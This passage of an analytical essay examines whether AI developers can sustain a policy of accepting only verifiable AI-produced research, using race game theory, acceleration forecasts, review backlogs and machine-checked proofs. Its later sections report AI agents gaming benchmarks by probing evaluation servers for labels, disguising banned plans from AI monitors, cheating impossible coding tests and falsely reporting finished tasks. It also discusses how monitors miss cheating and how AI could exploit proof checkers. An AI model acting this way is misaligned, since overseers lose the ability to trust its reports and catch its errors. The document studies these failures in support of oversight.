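The result on information depends on two assumptions that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager consider unrealistic in *Information in risky technology races*. One is that the more capable team always wins. They replace it with a "decisiveness" parameter, which sets how much a lead improves a team's chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, luck matters so much that cutting corners isn't worth it, and the race is perfectly safe whatever the teams know. Knowing rivals' capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is high. They offer this as a reason why leading AI labs have published capability results while continuing to invest in safety.

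The other assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. If losing teams can cause one too, each team benefits less from its own care, which gives it less reason to be careful. Weak teams still become more careful, because their choices now matter even if they lose, but the first effect is larger and total risk goes up. This version probably describes AI companies better than the original assumption, because a company in second place can still lose control of a model.

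In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team also chooses only once, so all it can do with information about its rivals is react to how close they are. Firms that observe each other over time can make their own restraint depend on the other's. This is why Fudenberg and Koh, whose firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, conclude that openness usually helps. (In *Racing to Ruin* they find one awkward exception. If trust is middling, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop, so that neither goes first.)

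In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at a fixed rate g, where 1 is a firm's top speed, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at rate α as it advances and shrink at rate β as its rival does. Call the effective rate of disaster λ. The model then has three regions:

- λ < (1 − g)(α − β): both firms race, and no promise to hold back is stable.
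- (1 − g)(α − β) ≤ λ ≤ (1 − g)α: racing and restraint are both stable.
- λ > (1 − g)α: restraint is stable and all-out racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms then gain less by running ahead of safety research, so a much smaller danger is enough to hold them back. For the same reason, if AI could produce checkable safety research quickly, a policy of accepting only verifiable results would be easier to keep. This holds only if firms have not already let safety fall too far behind. If they have, they lose more than they gain by waiting for it to catch up, so they keep racing.

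Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know λ, but an unverified safety argument can mislead firms about its value. Suppose the true λ is 1.2 and g is 0.5, which puts the firms in the region where racing is not stable. If a persuasive but wrong argument convinces both firms that λ is 0.4, they will behave as if they were in the region where restraint is impossible, even though the actual danger has not changed.

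In Gan's model, three racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits every lab's research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one lab follows the rule, its rivals slow down partly and the industry gets only part of the benefit. These figures describe a scenario that Gan borrows from forecasters and are not estimates of the real risk, but one lab's restraint would still achieve less than everyone's under milder assumptions. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, agree with Armstrong and colleagues that competition among more firms is worse, because when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed and less on safety.

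### A game between two developers

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises work together. Two developers are racing, and each can keep or break its policy of accepting only verifiable results. The chance of disaster is 5% if the winner kept the policy and 20% if the winner broke it. When both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A developer that breaks the policy alone wins 90% of the time. Winning safely is worth 1 and disaster is worth 0.

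The value of a rival's safe win is the important unknown. It corresponds to 1 − e in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If it is 0.5, then

both keep: 0.95 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.71

one breaks alone: 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.77

The other values follow in the same way:

| What happens | Rival's safe win worth 0.5 | Rival's safe win worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the policy | 0.71 | 0.86 |
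| This developer breaks it alone | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| This developer keeps it alone | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Both break it | 0.60 | 0.72 |

When a rival's win is worth 0.5 to a developer, the developer does better by breaking the policy whatever the rival does. This creates a prisoner's dilemma in which both developers break the policy and get 0.60 each, although each would get 0.71 if they both kept it.

When a rival's win is worth 0.8, the game is instead a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each developer does best by keeping the policy or breaking it, whichever it expects its rival to do. It should keep the policy if it thinks there is at least a 45% chance that its rival will. The game changes to a stag hunt when a rival's win is worth about 0.64.

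Now suppose an AI has written a convincing argument that the unchecked results are sound, so that the 20% risk looks like 8%. With a rival's win still worth 0.8, breaking the policy alone appears to give

0.9 × 0.92 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.8 ≈ 0.90

which is more than the 0.86 from keeping it together. The temptation is back. If both developers believe the argument, both break the policy, expecting 0.83 each and in fact getting 0.72. They don't need to be as wrong as this. Any estimate below about 13% makes breaking the policy alone look better. Two companies that wish each other well, and that would both have kept the policy if they had known the true risk, can therefore abandon it because of a mistake that the policy existed to prevent.

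The example depends heavily on the 90% figure. If a rival's win is worth 0.5, a developer that breaks the policy alone benefits only if it wins at least 73% of the time. When luck or existing advantages matter more than a few months' head start, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' less decisive races, two developers that trust each other can keep the policy even though each would much rather win. The example is also simpler than a real race because the developers are equally strong and choose only once, so neither can respond to a breach as it could under a matching commitment.

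### A developer suffers from the disaster too

AI developers would be among the victims of an AI disaster, so setting its value at 0 may understate how bad it is for them. With a developer's own safe win worth 1 and a rival's worth 0.5, a value of 0 makes the drop from a rival's safe win to disaster no larger than the drop from one's own safe win to a rival's. If disaster is worth −1 instead, a developer gets 0.66 when both keep the policy and 0.58 when it alone breaks it, so a developer that trusts its rival to keep the policy has no reason to break it.

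*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, makes this point about the race to superintelligence as a whole. If nobody builds it, nothing changes. If one side builds it, that side either wins or causes doom. Building alone is then a bad bet whenever

P(doom) > W / (W + D)

where W is the value of winning and D is how bad doom would be. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. In this version it makes no difference how much a side would hate to lose, because nobody loses if nobody builds. A verifiable-only policy is harder to sustain, since two developers that keep it are still racing and one of them will still come second.

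In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about states. When the harm from losing control is large enough relative to the advantage of winning, pausing is in each state's own interest. When the harm is smaller, there is a range in which both states would pause if they trusted each other, and another in which neither would pause. The paper also describes a fourth possibility that the two-developer game leaves out, in which the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A leading developer that keeps refusing unverifiable results could face the same situation.

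*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) holds that players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". A shared disaster harms a player equally whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when the player compares moving first with waiting.

How much the size of the disaster matters to a developer's decision depends on what its rival does. In the two-developer game, if the rival keeps its policy, a developer that breaks its own raises the chance of disaster from 5% to 18.5%, so the size of the disaster matters a lot. If the rival has already broken its policy, the developer raises the chance only from 18.5% to 20% by doing the same. Even a developer terrified of disaster then gains little safety by holding back, and it may prefer to be the one in control. Fear of disaster can therefore help sustain a policy that both developers already expect to hold, but it does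 much less to restore one that has collapsed.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on developers' self-interest to restrain them. First, a company considers its own losses but ignores most of everyone else's. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the market is large enough, firms in their model race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. Second, the people deciding may have personal reasons to hurry. One commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that, for an individual leader, getting superintelligence soon could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age.

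### The race to the top

Amodei replies, more optimistically, that competition can also reward caution. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete", and calls this a race to the top. In his second essay, Amodei says that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects with customers and the media. Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and presents the race to the top as a force against it. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when he defended the strategy in October 2026, he pointed to costly decisions such as holding back the model Mythos for four months.

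Competition plausibly improves some kinds of safety. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, although sceptical of the strategy, accepts that companies hurry to fix unreliable models when customers complain. Customers may also reward a public stand. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic's app topped Apple's download charts after the company stood up to the Pentagon.

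These rewards go to things people can see. Customers notice when a model deletes the wrong files, and anyone can follow a public quarrel with the government. But customers can't tell whether a company released its latest model because of a sound experiment or an argument that only looked sound, at least until something goes wrong. A developer can therefore gain a reputation for caution by announcing a policy of accepting only verifiable results, and would lose little of that reputation by quietly dropping it. The mechanism might work better through recruits than through customers, since researchers talk to each other and some of them would know what really happened. But researchers would have to care about this particular practice and be willing to talk about a decision their employer would prefer to keep private.

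Other critics object to the strategy as a whole. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that a company that leads others towards better practices also leads them towards superintelligence, and that what Anthropic regards as the top is still "woefully inadequate". Amodei partly agrees, writing that the race to the top works best for the leading company but that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz also worries that job candidates may tell Anthropic what they think it wants to hear, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts talent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that the company proposing to slow down is the one that is winning and preparing to go public. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against unregulated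 AI, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives".

Even a successful race to the top might only raise spending on safety, while companies still develop AI as fast as they can. In Gan's model, making every lab raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety research from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% under a common speed limit. Amodei seems to have moved toward favoring slower development too. By September 2026 he was arguing that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies also had to slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up.

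## How fast capability growth shrinks the time for checking

Even a developer without rivals could find it hard to keep refusing unverifiable results if its own models improved quickly. AI systems produce research faster with each model generation, but people still need about as long to think through a hard problem. The developer can always stop and wait for its reviewers, but as the models improve, each month of waiting postpones more progress and leaves more finished research unused, much of it probably correct.

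### A high pace and a jump

A takeoff can be fast because models improve quickly, or because one model turns out to be far more capable than the last. Quick improvement overloads reviewers, while a large jump in capability makes tests on earlier models poor evidence about the next one, no matter how much time reviewers have had.

Suppose a developer has a test for deception that works on its current model, and each ordinary step in capability has a 2% chance of producing a model that can fool the test. Over six steps, the chance that the test fails is about 11%. A developer that takes the steps one at a time can recheck the test after each, perhaps by planting deceptive behaviour in the new model and seeing whether the test finds it. It will then probably discover a failure when the model is only slightly too capable for the test. If a single training run covers all six steps, the chance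 of failure is still about 11%, but the developer's first opportunity to discover it comes with a model six steps more capable than the last one it checked. Its results from earlier models still hold for those models, but they are weak evidence about the new one.

More time helps when capabilities grow quickly, because reviewers can catch up. It helps much less with a jump in capabilities if the developer spends the time studying old models. Smaller steps would help more with a jump, for example stopping a training run partway and testing the half-trained model.

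Rapid progress can also look like a jump to testers. If thorough testing takes six months and a new generation arrives every two months, the newest fully tested model is always three generations behind the latest one.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, studied reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. On three of its four measures, these models brought a one-off rise in performance and also improved two to three times as fast as other models.

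Outsiders may struggle to tell whether capability growth has sped up or capabilities have only jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that capabilities otherwise grew at the old rate. The models Anthropic uses internally rule out that explanation, because they show faster growth too.

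### A growing review queue

Suppose a developer's reviewers can check 20 results a week. Its AI researchers also produce 20 a week at first, but their output doubles every three months.

| Months | New results a week | Share reviewers can check | Unchecked backlog | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | all | 0 | none |
| 3 | 40 | 1 in 2 | 115 | 6 weeks |
| 6 | 80 | 1 in 4 | 605 | 30 weeks |
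| 9 | 160 | 1 in 8 | 1,850 | 1.8 years |
| 12 | 320 | 1 in 16 | 4,590 | 4.4 years |

Hiring more reviewers would help only temporarily. Twice as many reviewers would keep up for three months, and ten times as many would keep up for about ten months. To keep up indefinitely, the developer would have to double its checking capacity every three months as well.

The numbers are invented, but output at real companies has grown a lot. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, assumed that Anthropic's code output had risen eightfold, which is three doublings. Research results don't necessarily grow as fast as code, though. In one of METR's scenarios, AI makes coding at least 23 times faster and researchers shift their time to other bottlenecks, but their overall productivity rises only 2.75-fold. If researchers spend some of the time they save on reviewing, faster coding also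 increases the capacity to check.

The developer also needs to check only the results it relies on, since the policy doesn't cover the rest. If a release depends on 40 results, the reviewers can check them in two weeks. Identifying those 40 is harder, because nobody has time to read a backlog of 4,590 results and the policy rules out accepting an AI's choice unchecked.

Some of the unread results may also contradict the ones that people have checked. Suppose five of the year's results contain evidence that the next model is deceptive. Reviewers who read one result in sixteen at random would miss all five 72% of the time. A sensible version of the policy would let AI reviewers flag anything that looks like a warning, which could reduce this risk.

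### A question that takes six months

Extra reviewers help even less with a conceptual question, because twelve people cannot do six months of thinking in two weeks. Suppose a developer needs six months of human thought to work out what would count as evidence that a model will still behave well once it has real power. If a new model generation arrives every two months, three more will have arrived by the time the developer has an answer.

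If every generation raises a new question of this kind and the developer waits for each answer, it gets four generations in two years instead of twelve. If its AI researchers then learn to produce a generation every month, the same wait still limits it to four in two years, instead of twenty-four. Complying with the policy now means giving up twenty generations rather than eight, even though the policy and the difficulty of the questions have not changed.

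The answer may also be out of date by the time it arrives. For example, an argument that a model could not carry out a long deception might depend on the model forgetting everything between tasks. If the model two generations later has lasting memory, the argument could hold only for the older model, which is no longer in use.

A developer can avoid some of this delay by starting early. Many conceptual questions don't depend on the details of a particular model, and those that people start thinking about two years in advance need not delay anything. This works better when capabilities grow at a high pace than when they jump, because a jump is more likely to raise questions nobody foresaw.

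### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on how fast capabilities are growing inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method and findings. METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

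METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it called the uncertainty high and would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, those scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other methods of analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

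METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. The check would have given some idea of whether safety research is keeping up. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without the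 conflict had reviewed this person's work. None of this suggests that METR is wrong, but readers have to trust its judgement about the most important evidence.

The number of results to check may have grown by much more than the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research effort the doubled pace would require. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so for better algorithms alone to double the overall pace, researchers must find them about two to three times as fast. This takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, effective labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's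 final guess is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about experiments. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test their ideas. This is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli uses a model in which

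software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Under this formula, doubling software progress takes about 3.5 times the labour if R&D compute stays fixed, but only twice the labour if compute also doubles. Once Tadepalli counts the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If that is right, reviewers would have less new work to check than Cotra's figure suggests, and limiting R&D compute would slow that work more.

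METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and there is some evidence that AI helps much less with other tasks, such as thinking through conceptual questions. If people could also think through those questions ten times as fast, a tenfold increase in the speed of research would not be a problem, because six months of thought would take 18 days, well within a two-month generation.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published later in November, is METR's update on the public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored them and considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.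 Designing evaluations and judging arguments are a large part of the alignment work that is hard to supervise. So for now, AI seems to be speeding up the production of results more than the thinking needed to judge them. Models could quickly get better at judging results, but a developer would then need a way to tell whether the models' judgement had become reliable.

### Forecasts of the next few years

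METR's assessment led several forecasters to expect much faster progress. The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of AI development, had released its previous forecast less than three months before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even the most aggressive version of their earlier model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026.

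All of the project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it could have only one of them. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their full model, fitted to METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. These dates span more than a year, although they draw on much the same evidence.

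Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within twelve months if developers do not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that period closer to 10% than to 1%. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that the hope is for AIs to work out a solution during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI progress feeds on itself. Under that plan, developers would receive the most important alignment results when they had the least time to check them.

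Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts that chance at over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Their main disagreement is about whether software improvements alone could drive an explosion. In that scenario, a company has a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data, but better AIs use them more efficiently, which yields still better AIs. This loop could fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to give it much credence. If a developer normally produces a new generation every six months, ten years of progress would be twenty generations, all arriving in the time people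 need to answer one question that takes six months.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running short of computing power for experiments, which counts against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, though a shortage could still slow progress later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns against plans that would fail if it arrived later.

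Naam (2026) is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of real research tasks that AI completes with 80% success. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecast in the AI Futures Project's original scenario, *AI 2027*, is more than 110 times as long as either figure. These gaps are a good reason not to treat benchmark trends as a direct measure of research output. They are less reassuring about the size of the review queue, since AI could produce an enormous number of results from short tasks.

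A policy of accepting only verifiable results could be hard to maintain even without an intelligence explosion. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if it never accelerates further, and he doubts that people could handle that pace. At three times the current pace, a developer that now has six months between generations would have two months. Under Erdil's median forecast, the developer would at least have years to train reviewers and start on questions that take a long time to answer, but he gives a faster outcome a 20% chance, which is high enough that counting on those years would be reckless.

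### When machines do the checking

Reviewers don't need to read everything if a machine can check it, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best example so far. A person reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about sixteen years to get through its 17 million lines of Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the checks run on 20 November, the day the proof was released. By 16:43 UTC, all 175,187 modules had compiled without errors. By about 18:17, Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof is valid, had accepted every one. Less than an hour later, a separately written checker accepted the full proof after a 28-minute run.

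Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool built on the same family of models that found the proof. The verdict came from the checking programs, which anyone could rerun, so accepting it did not break the rule against trusting the AI. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people reran the programs and got the same exported proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran another full set of checks and published the scripts.

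Better AI can also attack the checkers. Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an AI asked for a hard proof might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had seen no AI do this without being asked, but the Lean community encouraged people to write more independent checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner also built one with a formal proof of its correctness, just in time for the Riemann hypothesis. The checkers improved along with the AI because people could state exactly what a correct checker must do.

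AI can also speed up the checking of ordinary written arguments. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes another claimed proof of the hypothesis, a 940-page draft by a human author that appeared on the same day. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Even if AI critics can only reject arguments, they can save reviewers from spending months on flawed ones.

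### Whether faster checking helps alignment

A developer might use formal proofs to check parts of the software that confines or monitors a model, where engineers can state precisely what the code must do. Machine checking would also free reviewers for questions that need judgement. In the queue example, 320 results arrive each week by the end of the year. If machines can check half of them, the reviewers can check one in eight of the remaining 160, instead of one in sixteen of all 320.

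The developer would now have verified 180 of the 320 results, or 56%, but it would still have to wait six months if its next release depends on the conceptual question that takes that long.

The Riemann hypothesis was also unusually ready for machine checking, because experts had already vetted its formal statement. Understanding the proof is taking much longer than checking it. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with the help of several AI models, was 265 pages long and still reduced the result to thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Mathematicians can use the theorem anyway, because it will not become false. But an alignment researcher often has to know why a training method works before deciding whether it will work on a more capable model, and a successful test on the current model may not be enough to tell.

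Faster checking could leave less time for the questions that machines can't settle. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics because computers can check the answers automatically. AI can therefore improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to check, which include much of the work of building the next model. If better checking shortens a model generation from two months to one, a question that takes six months to answer spans six generations instead of three.

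Whether this helps alignment depends mostly on what the developer does with the time it saves. The developer could move reviewers from code and proofs to the conceptual questions, and wait for them to finish before proceeding. Or it could use the time to train its next model sooner. Unanswered questions might then accumulate faster than before, even if every result the developer relied on had been verified.

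## How the policy can weaken without being repealed

If a developer's reviewers fall behind, it can keep its verifiable-only policy as written but apply it less strictly, rather than wait for them or drop the policy. Somebody inside the company has to decide which checks are reliable, what a result has shown, and whether a gate applies to a given model. These decisions can become more lenient over time without anyone changing the rule or even meaning to weaken it.

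### A benchmark stands in for the property

A company that cannot tell whether its next model is honest can still measure how the model scores on an honesty benchmark. People can check the score, so a safety report that cites it seems to comply with the policy. The company breaks the policy only when it takes the score to show whether the model is honest, and nobody has to write that inference down.

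AI agents are already good at improving such scores. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents an experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which a strong model learned from a weaker one, as a test of whether language models could help to align themselves. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel and shared their findings and code. They did far better than the two human researchers, but they also worked more hours. A commentary by Intelligibberish (2026) puts the cost at about $22 per agent-hour. At that rate, the $18,000 bill covers roughly 800 hours, while two people each working seven eight-hour days would put in 112.

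Some agents looked for ways to score well without solving the problem. According to *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, an online summary of the experiment, one agent guessed the most common answers to maths questions, another probed the evaluation server for the correct labels, and a third executed code directly. The score is meant to measure how much a strong student can learn from a weak teacher, but tricks like these can raise it without any help from the teacher.

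Once people have ruled out such shortcuts, they can rerun the published code to verify that a particular student reached a particular score. They still have to judge whether a weak model teaching a stronger one resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The researchers could score the student against the true answers, but nobody will have the true answers to questions that only the smarter AI can solve.

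In August 2026, Chen and colleagues covered more problems and took more precautions. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking, and had teams of five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train these failures out of small open-weight models. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a team could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each benchmark b:

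closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

They combined these figures with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve on every benchmark. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. They also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

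For each of the ten failures, the researchers hid one extra benchmark from the agents, and the agents' top method beat the untrained model on it every time. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always did better under Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in adversarial conversations. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

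For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and improve their ideas. The humans also offered only about four ideas per failure, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 methods. If both sets of scores came from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would still typically be about 1.6 standard deviations above the best of four. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, while people choose or build the benchmarks.

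That division of labour leaves people with the hardest judgement, which is whether the benchmarks measure the right things. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* calls its tests "only proxies" for misbehaviour in real use, and says it did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it. Some failures may also appear only over days of work, which makes them far slower to study than failures that can be tested with 30 minutes of training.

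An earlier version of the paper made larger claims. Its title described agents that "reliably" mitigate alignment failures, while the later title refers to "well-characterized" failures. The earlier text also said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, while the later text refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". The narrower wording fits the evidence better, because a language model grades the answers on some of the benchmarks.

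The researchers also changed how they used Petri, which is less obvious. In the main experiments nobody selected methods by their Petri scores, so the audit was an independent test. In the trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the agent optimised Petri scores directly. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts it reached 65%, against 72% for the released model. The researchers disclose this, and the choice was sensible because frontier models already work as agents and Petri examines how a model behaves. But the 65% is weaker evidence than the small models' Petri results, because the agent had optimised against the same kind of audit. A developer could optimise against each new test in this way until it had no independent tests left.

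An outside observer would see this kind of erosion mainly in the wording of safety reports. A company that used to report lower scores on a deception benchmark might begin to cite the same benchmark as showing that its model is less deceptive. The observer could also look for a test that the company used both in training and in its case for release, or a list of tests that stays the same while the models gain new abilities.

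### AI reviewers replace people

Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them, so the researchers had AI monitors do most of the checking. One monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.8, read each method's code before training and approved it only if it followed the rules. Another compared the code with the agent's written description, which the agent could not change after seeing the results. After each run, a third monitor scanned the whole record for cheating, and Opus 4.8 reviewed anything that monitor flagged.

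The monitors confirmed cheating in 39 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten runs involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to disguise a banned plan from its reviewer. Some runs involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none produced a method that the researchers reported.

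These are only the cases that the monitors caught. If they caught half, there were about 78 cheating runs, and 39 went undetected. The agents and their monitors were also the same model, so they could share blind spots. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more reward-seeking agent might tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs. The operating system kept the hidden benchmark out of the agents' reach, a safeguard that does not depend on an AI's judgement. A developer with a verifiable-only policy could rely on that safeguard, but it would have to measure how often the monitors miss cheating before relying on them.

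Inside a company, AI might gradually take over the work of review. At first people read every result and an AI adds comments. The comments prove useful, so people start to read only the results the AI flags, and later only its summaries of them. The company still has human reviewers and can still describe its results as reviewed, but no person sees the errors the AI misses.

An outsider reading the safety report would probably not notice that the policy had weakened, unless the company published how many results each person had checked, which model checked the rest, and how many planted errors that model caught. If several times as many results are reviewed by the same number of reviewers, either people are reading less of each result or an AI is doing the reading.

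### Overloaded reviewers

Human reviewers can also stay in place and gradually stop finding errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one could notice that it is wrong. It is partly sensible, because a reviewer who has read a hundred sound results from an AI has some reason to expect the next one to be sound. But a reviewer who therefore spends less time on the next result is less likely to notice if it is wrong.

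Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect more trouble reviewing an AI's work than a colleague's. Reviewers have learned from human research where mistakes are easy to miss, but an AI may make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. It may also misreport its own work. They cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. They think people can catch many such errors fairly easily now, but that errors could become more difficult to catch as tasks become harder to verify.

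Heavy workloads make all of this worse. In the earlier example of a review queue, suppose one result in twenty is wrong, reviewers never reject a sound one, and they have 40 hours a week between them. They now read everything faster instead of letting a backlog build up. The shares of errors caught are invented.

| | At first | After nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Results a week | 20 | 160 |
| Time per result | 2 hours | 15 minutes |
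| Share of errors caught | 80% | 30% |
| Wrong results approved a week | 0.2 | 5.6 |
| Share of all results rejected | 4% | 1.5% |

Reviewers now approve 28 times as many wrong results, and the share they reject has fallen by more than half. A manager could easily take the lower rejection rate as a sign that the AI's research has improved and conclude that 15 minutes is enough. Reviewers have little reason to object, since they may have to explain a delay if they reject a result and may never find out if they approve a bad one.

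Outsiders would see no backlog and few rejected results, which they would also see at a company with excellent AI researchers. Planting errors for reviewers to find would distinguish the two, because in this example the share that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 30%. Few outsiders could run this test, but a company could run it on its own staff with little effort and publish the result.

### Exceptions for urgent cases

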